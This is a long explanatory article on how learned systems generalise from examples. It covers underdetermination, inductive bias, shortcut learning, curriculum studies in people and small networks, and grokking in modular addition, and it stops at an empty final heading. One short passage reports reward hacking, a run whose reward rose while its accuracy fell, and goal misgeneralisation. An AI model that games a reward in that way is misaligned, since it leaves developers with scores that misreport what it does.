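# How learned systems generalise from worked examples, and whether early errors last

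## Why examples do not settle the rule

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a system works out how to do a task from data instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Much of that data consists of worked examples, which pair an input with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "cow", a sentence with its translation, or a sum with its result and sometimes the steps. Researchers also call a worked example a training example when a system trains on it. The goal is generalisation, which means giving correct answers for inputs that were not among the examples. To generalise, the system needs a rule, meaning a way of getting from any input to an answer, whether or not anyone could write it down.

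The people who choose the examples usually have one rule in mind, the intended rule. Rival rules fit the same examples but give different answers elsewhere. On the examples, a system that has learned a rival rule behaves exactly like one that has learned the intended rule. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one theory. In machine learning, a system that starts with the wrong rule may or may not drop it when later examples contradict it.

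### Eight bowls of oats

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour, and whether it reeks. These features make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible bowls. Suppose someone has tried the six that are not both hot and bright, and none was tasty. Each of the two untried bowls could be tasty or not, so 2² = 4 rules fit everything the person knows.

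| Rule | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| Oats are never tasty | not tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty only if hot, bright and reeking | not tasty | tasty |
| Tasty only if hot, bright and not reeking | tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty whenever hot and bright | tasty | tasty |

All four rules fit the six examples, so the examples give no reason to prefer one. The two untried bowls could turn out in four ways. Whichever rule a learner chooses, it gets both bowls right in one of these cases, one bowl right in two, and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, it is right half the time, the same as guessing by coin flip.

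A diagnostic case is an input on which the intended rule and a rival rule give different answers. Which inputs are diagnostic depends on the two rules being compared. If the intended rule is "tasty whenever hot and bright" and the learner has learned "never tasty", both untried bowls are diagnostic. If the learner has instead learned "hot, bright and not reeking", only the reeking bowl is diagnostic.

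In general, n yes/no features give 2^n possible inputs. Labelling m different inputs fixes the answers on those and leaves 2^n − m free, so 2^(2^n − m) rules fit the labels. Each further label halves that number, but it can stay large even when nearly all the inputs are labelled. Ten features give 1,024 inputs, and after a person has labelled 1,000 of them, 2^24 rules still fit, nearly 17 million. A photograph or a paragraph of text has far more than ten features.

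### Inductive bias

The examples do not determine which of the fitting rules a learner ends up with, so something else must. This is called inductive bias, and it can include the design of the network, its starting state, the order of the examples and a penalty on complicated answers. The counting argument implies that every learner that does better than chance on some problems has such a bias and does worse than chance on others.

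Mathematicians have formalised this in the no-free-lunch theorems. In the best-known version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs when all possible yes/no problems are weighted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that no learning method is better than any other. They argue that weighting all problems equally already assumes that learning is impossible, because it assumes that the answers seen so far carry no information about the rest, and they see no reason to grant this. Their criticism still allows the more modest claim that any procedure that goes from data alone to a rule must have a bias of its own. They add that many standard methods also take a set of candidate rules chosen by the user, and that such a method can fairly be judged relative to that choice.

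Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer two reasons why learning works so well in practice. First, real problems have structure, so a short computer program can reproduce their answers, which is true of almost no randomly drawn labelling. Second, neural networks are biased towards solutions that short programs can produce. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences generated by a simple formula, and untrained language models with random settings showed the same bias. Researchers use the term "simplicity bias" for a learner's tendency to pick up simple rules first, or to prefer them among rules that fit.

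*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess the rule that sends every number to itself, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits as well, because the product is zero at all three examples. The second rule sends 0 to 9, whereas the first sends it to 0. In all, 19^16 rules fit the examples, or about 288 quintillion.

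The usual advice is to search only a small family of rules, so that a match with the examples is unlikely to be luck. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the odd cubic rule and the obvious guess, a straight line, each belong to a family of exactly 361 rules. People's sense that the cubic family is contrived is itself a bias. The paper also argues that past experience cannot supply the first bias, because one can treat each earlier problem as a single example in a larger learning problem, where the same count applies. It proposes favouring rules that are easy to reach from the information a learner already has.

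Each system has a bias, and nobody can tell what it is from the examples. For anyone who wants to know what a particular system has learned, this matters more than the debate over what could justify a bias.

### What a held-out test can show

The usual check on a trained system is a held-out test. Before training, researchers set aside a random portion of the examples, and afterwards they count how many of these the system gets right. A system that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly, so the test eliminates many bad rules. It also gives a decent estimate of the system's accuracy on further inputs from the same source. If a system gets 95% of 1,000 held-out examples right, its true accuracy on that source is probably within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

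The score does not measure how a network behaves on inputs that the source never produces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). The held-out pictures had the same pattern, so all three rules would have passed, and the network did very well. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its score fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had gone by position. People shown the same pictures tend to go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network that processes every part of the image in the same way could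 not have taken this shortcut, because its architecture biases it against using position.

Inputs that the source rarely produces cause nearly as much trouble as inputs it never produces. Suppose the intended rule and its rival give different answers on only one input in 10,000. About nine times out of ten, a random test of 1,000 examples will contain no such input, and both rules will get the same score.

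D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways a system can learn an unintended rule. Sometimes that rule earns a better held-out score than the intended one. They cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Because the ink reflects the doctors' judgement, a system that ignored it would score lower on data from the same clinics, but the ink will be missing when the system is supposed to make the diagnosis itself. In other cases the rules score equally well, and small accidents of training determine which one the system learns. To demonstrate this, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training with arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The resulting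 systems had equivalent held-out scores but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The rule found in one run is therefore weak evidence of what the next run will learn, even with the same data and design.

### Three ways of learning from examples

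A present-day language model learns in more than one way. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the stages for a fully open family of models from Swiss institutions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over some 15 trillion tokens of text. Pretraining then continued with images and audio added. Next came fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), then reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the answers, and finally training on preferences between answers.

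Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both use gradient descent on correct answers. A neural network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights (8 billion in the smaller Apertus model), and they determine what it outputs for any input. The loss is a number for how far the outputs are from the correct answers. For language models it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text: 0.11 if the model gave it 90%, 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

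new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a system has a single weight w and answers w times its input, and its only training example pairs the input 1 with the correct answer 3. If w is 1, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope with respect to w is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises w to 1.4 and lowers the error to 2.56. Training a large model means repeating this for billions of weights at once, over many batches of examples.

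The loss depends only on the training examples, so two rules that fit them equally well have the same loss. Which rule the network reaches depends on where its weights started and which way they moved. Once it reaches a rule that fits every example, the slopes of the loss are close to zero and the training steps become tiny. The weights then stay roughly where they are unless an example contradicts the rule or something else in the training, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps shifting them.

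Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works from the system's own attempts. The system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce answers prepared in advance. The scorer may be a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or an ordinary program that runs a unit test or looks for an exact match. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on Verma's own training runs, covers scoring by ordinary programs.

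Rewards also underdetermine what a system learns, because training reinforces any behaviour that earns the score, whether or not the designer intended it. Verma mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In a related failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not mean to reward.

In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A user puts examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The model loses whatever it picks up this way once the prompt is gone, unless someone later trains a model on the text it produced.

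A model can learn different rules from the same examples depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave an invented celebrity's name before a one-line description. They then supplied a description and tested whether the model would pick the right name. It scored near zero because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. With the entire dataset in the prompt, the model's answers were nearly all correct. The gap was smaller when the reversed fact belonged to a larger set of related facts, where fine-tuning alone did somewhat better than chance.

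Ghosh and colleagues got a different result when they tested 18 open models on strings from artificial grammars. Fine-tuning generalised better to new strings from the same grammar, and the two routes did equally well on other grammars. Facts about people are very different from the syntax of made-up strings, so we can't tell from these two studies which route generalises better overall. But Ghosh and colleagues also found that the two routes assigned similar probabilities to the same strings when the model had only partly learned the grammar, and that the probabilities differed more once it had learned the grammar well. Inductive bias therefore depends on how the model learns as well as on the model itself.

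### When an early error lasts

An early wrong rule does little harm if the next few contrary examples remove it. Entrenchment means that the rule persists after the system has received examples that contradict it. The term is easy to use loosely, so it helps to tie it to things researchers can measure.

One measure of whether an early error lasts is how long it takes to correct. Researchers train a system on examples that favour the wrong rule, switch to correct examples that contradict it, and count the training steps until the system answers the diagnostic cases correctly. They also train a fresh system of the same design on the correct examples alone. If the first system needs more steps on the correct examples than the fresh one, its early training has slowed its learning of the right rule. Without this comparison, a slow correction might only mean that the task is hard.

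Another question is whether the wrong answers survive a good deal of training on correct examples. The result depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. Suppose the intended rule for the oats is "tasty whenever hot and bright", but a system has learned "never tasty". A bowl that is hot but dull is a neighbour case, an input close to a diagnostic case on which the old wrong rule happens to give the right answer. If the test were full of such bowls, the system would seem to have been corrected even if it still followed the old rule. If someone corrects the system with the hot, bright, reeking bowl alone, it may switch to "tasty only if hot, bright and reeking". This is a replacement rule, a new wrong rule adopted when the old one was corrected. The system then gets the reeking bowl right but still fails on the hot, bright bowl that doesn't reek.

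The last measure is inheritance, which is whether the wrong rule passes into later outputs or later models. A language model's earlier sentences become part of the prompt for its later ones, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. The natural comparison is with a model trained on the same material without the affected outputs. A wrong rule can last by one measure and not by another. It may be slow to unlearn and still disappear completely, or a developer may remove it from one model after that model's outputs have gone into the training data for the next.

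Gradient descent gives a reason to expect some entrenchment of early errors. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, point out that when a network has learned early on to ignore a feature, that feature produces almost no activity inside it. The gradients for the relevant weights are then close to zero, so later examples that depend on the feature change those weights only slowly. People do not learn by gradient descent, but in earlier experiments that Rubruck and colleagues cite, participants who had learned that colour was irrelevant could go through hundreds of trials without noticing that it now predicted the answer perfectly. Even a weak gradient still changes the weights, however, and the length of the delay in a given system has to be measured.

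The cases range from networks small enough for researchers to work out the rule from the weights to language models in everyday use. The same three questions apply to each: which rule the system learned, whether an early wrong rule lasted through later training, and how anyone could tell, given that a rival rule can also pass the held-out test.

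## A rule with exceptions, learned by people and small networks

Even a task with only eight possible inputs can show learners forming an early wrong rule, and some of them later abandoning it. Rubruck and colleagues asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. One feature, which varied from person to person, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. If the feature was wings, for example, bugs with round wings were good and bugs with double wings were bad, except that the labels swapped for one combination of body and antennae. The intended rule includes the swap. The rival rule, "go by the wings", gets only the two exceptions wrong, so these are the diagnostic cases that show which rule a learner is using.

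### Three training orders

Each person sorted 240 bugs in five blocks of 48 and was told the correct answer after every choice. They then took a short test without feedback. Everyone saw the same number of exceptions, but each of three groups followed a different curriculum, the term researchers use for a planned order of examples. In the simple-to-complex group, exceptions rose in even steps from none of the first block to half of the last. The complex-to-simple group saw the same blocks in reverse order. The third group saw 25% exceptions in every block.

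For every person, Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network on that person's exact sequence. Each network had three inputs, 32 hidden units and one output, and its weights started close to zero. To identify each learner's strategy, they compared its answers with ten candidates, including the simple rule, the rule plus exceptions, rules based on the wrong feature, and guessing. The table gives the best-fitting strategy at the final test. That test had only 16 questions, so the strategy assigned to any one learner is uncertain.

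| Order of examples | People: rule plus exceptions | People: simple rule only | Networks: rule plus exceptions | Networks: simple rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Fixed mixture | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The networks resemble the people partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random slips to match the people's average accuracy. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order depends less on that choice, since it appeared for exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

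The clearest sign that learners were using the wrong rule came early. With the fixed mixture, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first block. All 63 networks in that group also fell below 50%, with an average low point of 34%. Guessing would get about half right, so scoring reliably lower requires a rule that gives the wrong answer on these bugs, as the simple rule does.

In the fixed-mixture group, 30% of people and 40% of networks still followed the simple rule at the end of the experiment, after 60 corrected exceptions. But the simple rule was also a step towards learning the exceptions. People who followed it in one block had a 30% chance of using the rule plus exceptions in the next, compared with 11.5% for people using any other strategy. In the simple-to-complex group, 87.5% of people were following the simple rule in the second block, yet this group learned the exceptions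 best, so a firm early error did not prevent correction when many contrary examples followed.

The simple-to-complex learners had just finished a block that was half exceptions, while the complex-to-simple learners had just finished one with none, so this difference may have affected the comparison. Rubruck and colleagues therefore retrained the networks with one more block, using the same ordinary mixture for all of them. The simple-to-complex advantage on exceptions shrank from 6.3 percentage points to 4.0. The complex-to-simple disadvantage disappeared after these 48 extra trials, which showed that it came from a lack of recent exceptions. The researchers did not give people the extra block, so the low figure of 19.4% may be just as temporary.

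### Why the strongest pattern comes first

Simplicity bias has an exact mathematical description in a simpler kind of network. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies networks that only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. A two-layer network of this kind applies two sets of weights in turn. It can't compute anything a one-layer network can't, but it learns very differently.

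The analysis splits the training data into patterns, each of which links a group of inputs to a group of answers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with properties such as moving, flying and having petals. The split between animals and plants accounts for more of these data than the split between the bird and the fish, so it is a stronger pattern. (Formally, the strength s is a singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and answers.) If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights small, the amount of a pattern that the network has learned by time t is

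a(t) = s·e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a0)

Here a0 is the starting value and T is the learning time constant, which is larger when the learning rate is smaller. The formula gives a0 at the start and approaches s after long training. Setting a(t) equal to s/2 and solving for t gives

time to half strength = (T/2s) × ln(s/a0 − 1)

With a0 = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at 1.33T and a pattern of strength 1 at 3.45T. The weaker pattern has reached only 1.4% of its final strength at 1.33T, and only 3% at 1.70T, when the stronger one is 90% complete. After it learns the stronger pattern and before it learns the weaker one, the network gives almost the same answers as it would if the weaker pattern did not exist. In a one-layer network that starts near zero, both patterns would reach half strength at about 0.69T.

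The difference comes from the way two weights in series affect each other's gradients. Call the weight into the hidden layer p and the weight out of it q, so that the network's version of the pattern has strength p × q. In the equations that Saxe and colleagues derived,

speed of p = q(s − pq)/T and speed of q = p(s − pq)/T

Each weight's speed depends on the remaining error, which is the term in brackets, and on the size of the other weight. For s = 1 and p = q = 0.01, the error is near its maximum, but each weight moves at only 0.01/T. At p = q = 0.5 the error is smaller and the speed is 0.375/T, nearly 40 times higher. Growth is therefore slow at first and then sudden, and it speeds up sooner for a stronger pattern.

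This theory applies to the bugs only by analogy. The deciding feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label (six agreements minus two disagreements, divided by eight), and the other two features have a correlation of zero. A linear network would learn the simple rule and then stop, because no weighted sum of the three features sorts all eight bugs correctly. The networks in the experiment could learn the exceptions because their hidden units switch off below a threshold, which lets them respond to combinations of features. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed their curves fairly closely on one task, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

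### Recovering a discarded feature

The two speed equations also explain why gradients are weak on a feature that a network has learned to ignore. While the feature is irrelevant, its pattern has strength zero and training shrinks p × q, so when the feature starts to matter, both weights are tiny and each slows the other's growth. In the half-strength formula, this means a smaller a0. Reducing a0 from 0.001 to 0.00001 moves the half-learned point of a pattern of strength 1 from 3.45T to 5.76T, so a starting value 100 times smaller makes learning take about two-thirds longer. Gradient descent in linear networks also has no wrong solution where it can settle permanently, so the theory predicts that the delay eventually ends.

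Rubruck and colleagues tested the idea with 1,027 new people and a matching network for each. Half of the learners first sorted a different set of bugs by a single feature, and the other half by a rule that needed two features at once. All then moved on to a task with six regular bugs and two exceptions. After the single-feature training, the networks' hidden activity varied along essentially one direction (1.09 on a measure of how many directions it uses, against 2.93 after the two-feature training). With a fixed mixture of exceptions, the single-feature networks ended training with 70.8% of exceptions right, and the two-feature networks with 73.8%. This small gap shows the effect of one kind of earlier training relative to the other, not relative to no earlier training.

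The simple-to-complex order helped the single-feature networks more, improving their accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points, against 1.8 for the others. In a further run, the researchers froze the first layer of weights so that early training could not shrink the hidden activity. The order of examples still helped, but the difference between the two training histories disappeared. This is good evidence that the collapsed hidden activity caused the difference, rather than something learned in the output weights. People showed a similar pattern. After single-feature training, the simple-to-complex order raised the share of people using the rule plus exceptions in the last block from 41.7% to 78.8%, compared with a rise from 51.4% to 73.4% after training on the two-feature rule. Averaged over both orders, the earlier training made no detectable difference to people's test scores.

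An early simple rule can, however, become permanent. Boursier and Flammarion (2025) prove this in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* for a network with thresholded hidden units and three training examples. On a graph, the examples form a shallow V, with the middle point below the straight line that best fits all three. Two hidden units could fit them exactly. But if the starting weights are small, the hidden units that push the output up all align in the same direction before any is large enough to affect the output. They then grow together, act as a single unit and fit the straight line. Bending the line would take a unit that responds to only some of the points, and any small step towards adding one increases the error. The network therefore stays on the line, however many hidden units it has and however long it trains. In the demonstration run, the units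 had aligned by about step 3,000, and the network was still on the straight line after 2 million steps.

The proof assumes smooth training on all the examples at once. Ordinary training takes larger steps on random batches, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes how such steps can erase traces of the starting weights that smooth training may preserve. The result therefore proves that permanent entrenchment is possible, but not how common it is. Early data also has lasting harmful effects in image networks that first train on blurred pictures, which researchers describe in terms of critical periods.

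### A constant answer before any rule

Networks often go through an even simpler stage before they use any feature. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn to give the average of the training answers, whatever the input. If 80% of the labels are "good", the network first gives every input a score of about 0.8. They proved that this must happen in linear networks with bias terms (adjustable numbers added regardless of the input) on tasks with symmetry like theirs. Image networks went through the same stage even without bias terms, because images of different digits have a lot in common. The stage disappeared when the researchers removed this overlap by moving each digit class to its own part of a larger picture.

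People who learned over three days which plants grow on which planets made a similar mistake early on, when they too often chose the plants that were correct for many planets. The researchers could not tell whether overlap between the pictures or something built into the learners caused this. The bug task would not have revealed such a stage, because half of the bugs are good, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%, the same as guessing.

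The constant answer is also relevant to a puzzling result about exceptions. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained networks to reproduce a sine wave with one stretch raised by 0.8. The wave is the rule and the raised stretch, about 15% of the examples, is the exception. He measured how far the network's output on that stretch was above the plain wave, so 0 means following the rule and 0.8 means getting the exception right. The output reached about 0.65 early in training, fell to 0.43 while the rest of the curve improved, and then climbed towards 0.8. Researchers call this middle phase overregularisation, the application of a general rule to its exceptions. It was strongest when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost vanished at 40%. It did not occur with one of the three other curves he tried.

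Sabatelli concludes that the networks learned part of the exception early and then lost it. But a network that gave a constant answer would produce much the same trace. The training answers average about 0.12, and the plain wave averages about −0.70 over the measured stretch, so a flat output of 0.12 would score 0.82 on his scale without any learning of the exception. As the network fitted the wave, its output on that stretch would drop towards the rule and recover later. On the curve that showed no dip, the rule averages about 0.48 over the same stretch, so a flat output would start at −0.36, on the wrong side of the rule, with no early success to lose. The fall towards the rule and the later recovery are real either way, but the evidence that the networks had first learned part of the exception is weak.

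### The past-tense network of 1986

The term "overregularisation" comes from research on children. A child may say "went", later switch to "goed", and eventually return to "went". Psychologists had often taken "goed" as a sign that the child had acquired an explicit rule. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, set out to reproduce the sequence in a network without one. Their 1986 network converted the sound pattern of a verb's base form into that of its past tense. It had no list of words, no rules and no hidden units, as McConville and Thompson (2012) point out in a lecture on the model, *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'*. It still learned both regular and irregular verbs, and for a while it put regular endings on irregular verbs.

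Critics objected to the order of the examples. Rumelhart and McClelland had begun with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added several hundred that were mostly regular. The errors appeared when the mixture changed, and the critics saw no equally abrupt change in what children hear. The linear theory gives some support to their suspicion that the change caused the errors, because a network with one layer of weights lacks the mechanism that makes learning speed up for strong patterns before weak ones. Sabatelli's networks went through their dip with an unchanging mixture, but this doesn't answer the objection if they began by giving every input the same answer, because they then never had the equivalent of the child's early, correct "went".

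A second dispute was over whether the mind handles regular and irregular verbs with one system or two. The psychologist Steven Pinker and his colleagues proposed two, a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson list the predictions of this proposal in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply to any verb regardless of sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule alone. On the network account, the ending should spread gradually, depend on sound and meaning, and come from the same system as the irregular forms. Showing that a network makes the same errors as children does not settle the dispute, because both accounts were designed to explain those errors.

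### The distance to large models

In the bug experiment, every input in the final test had already appeared in training. The test therefore measured whether a learner had worked out all eight answers. It could not measure how a rule extends to new inputs, which is the main concern with a language model. Rubruck and colleagues could also list every plausible strategy in advance, which no one can do for a model trained on trillions of words.

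The networks also started from tiny random weights, which favours learning strong patterns first. Boursier and Flammarion note that with large starting weights, training can fit the examples while barely changing what the hidden units respond to. A language model about to be fine-tuned differs from both cases because pretraining has already given it many features. Rubruck and colleagues acknowledge that ordering examples into a curriculum does not reliably help deep networks, and that in their own networks, worse performance on regular bugs can cancel the benefit when exceptions are rare enough.

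Studies also differ on what counts as simple. In the bug task, a simple rule uses one feature. In the linear theory, the rule learned first is the strongest pattern, and in other work it is the smoothest curve. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* warns that these notions are not equivalent. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead measure simplicity by description length. Writing down a rule takes a certain number of bits, and correcting its mistakes takes more. Suppose that adding the exceptions to a rule takes 50 extra bits. If the simple rule is wrong on a quarter of the examples, correcting it takes 0.81 bits per example, so the longer rule gives a shorter total description after about 62 examples. If the simple rule is wrong on one example in 100, it takes about 620 examples to reach that point. On a partly artificial benchmark,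 Marty and colleagues found that as the amount of data grew, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order this theory predicts.

On that view, a network that still follows the simple rule after 240 trials may just have been trained on too little data. The length of training also matters, even when the set of examples is fixed. Small networks that learn modular addition can switch to a different rule long after they first get every training answer right, a change known as grokking.

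## Modular addition: memorised answers replaced by a rule

Modular addition wraps round to 0 at a fixed number. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 gives 7. The table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. Researchers train a network on a random part of the table and test it on the rest. They present each number as an unrelated symbol, so the network has to learn from the sums alone that 8 comes after 7.

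A network can fit the training sums by learning to add or by memorising each answer separately. Memorising fails on most of the addition table, so here an ordinary held-out test can distinguish them.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that small networks could memorise first and learn the rule much later. In their most extreme run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1 million, though it had received no new examples. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding.

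The delay grows quickly as the training set shrinks. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. On some tables, the networks never generalised. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

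### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of one such network to work out the rule it had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind current language models, on 30% of the sums modulo 113. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), it answered nearly all the other sums correctly. It did so by turning each number into a rotation and adding the angles.

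The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 gives 2. Seven equal steps make a full circle, so each step is 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes an angle A of 257.1 degrees, and 4 becomes an angle B of 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees. Those 102.9 degrees are two steps, so the answer is 2.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

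cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

It then scores every possible answer. For an answer with angle C, the score is cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C. This equals cos(A + B − C), which has its maximum of 1 when C matches A + B. The first row of the table shows these scores. The second row repeats the calculation with each unit counting as two steps round the circle instead of one.

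| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per unit | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two steps per unit | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both rows peak at the right answer but differ at the wrong ones, so adding them widens the gap between the right answer and the next highest from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding rows matters more modulo 113, because 113 points sit closer together on the circle. The network used five step sizes, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel.

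The first clue to this method was that the numbers representing each symbol rose and fell in waves, almost entirely at six frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues then tested their interpretation by editing the network. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its outputs, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five. When they blocked the ten signals that the outputs draw from the hidden units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, the loss rose to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by spreading its guesses evenly over all 113 answers. These edits are stronger evidence than the waves alone, because they show that the network depends on the mechanism.

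Four more networks, trained with other random seeds, learned the same method. The seed changed which three or four frequencies each network used, but hardly changed its answers.

### Progress before the test score moves

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the rule at earlier stages of training, as it formed. They tracked it with what they called progress measures, which change steadily before the network's behaviour does. For one measure, they kept only the five frequencies in the outputs and calculated the loss, which falls as the rule gets better. For another, they removed the five frequencies and calculated the loss on the training sums, which rises when the network starts to depend on the rule for answers it had memorised. The two measures divide the training into three phases.

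| Phase | Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Building the rule | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Removing the memorised answers | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the rule before its test score improved. For about 8,000 epochs, anyone looking only at its answers would have concluded that it was still just memorising. The memorised answers lasted a long time, but the network was replacing them the whole time its scores were flat.

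Researchers usually derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training, a practical weakness that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies, so nobody needs to know the final five, but it still requires knowing that the solution will consist of waves. They also could not predict when the test score would jump. People who audit large language models rarely have even a rough idea of the finished mechanism.

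### Why the network switches

A network that already gets every training sum right seems to have no reason to change. The usual explanation for the switch is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many training methods include:

total loss = loss on the answers + (penalty strength ÷ 2) × sum of squared weights

Even when the network answers every training example correctly, it can lower the first term by giving the right answers higher scores. That normally takes larger weights, which increase the penalty. The total therefore falls whenever the network produces the same scores with smaller weights.

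Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that, given enough examples, a network can fit them with smaller weights by learning the general rule than by memorising the answers. Each extra sum the network memorises requires larger weights, whereas a rule for addition covers extra sums with the same weights. Memorising therefore needs smaller weights when there are very few examples, but above some critical amount of data the rule needs smaller ones, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

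This explains why the rule eventually replaces memorised answers, but not why the change is delayed. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the rule more slowly. They built a small simulation in which a ready-made mechanism for the rule competed with one for memorised answers. Each had two weights in series, the arrangement that makes weak patterns slow to grow in linear networks, and the rule started with much smaller weights. Memorising incurred four times the penalty for the same scores. The simulation reproduced the delay, with the rule growing noticeably only by about step 2,500. When both mechanisms started with equal weights, the delay vanished, and when the rule incurred the larger penalty, it never replaced memorisation. But the researchers built the slow start into the simulation, and they list its cause in real networks as an open question.

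They also measured how large the weights of real networks had to be to reach a given score. To study memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. To study the rule, they used networks trained on so much of the table that nearly all of their output came from the waves. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the weights of the rule-following networks stayed about the same size. Different seeds gave quite different values, but the trends were as predicted.

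### Losing the rule again

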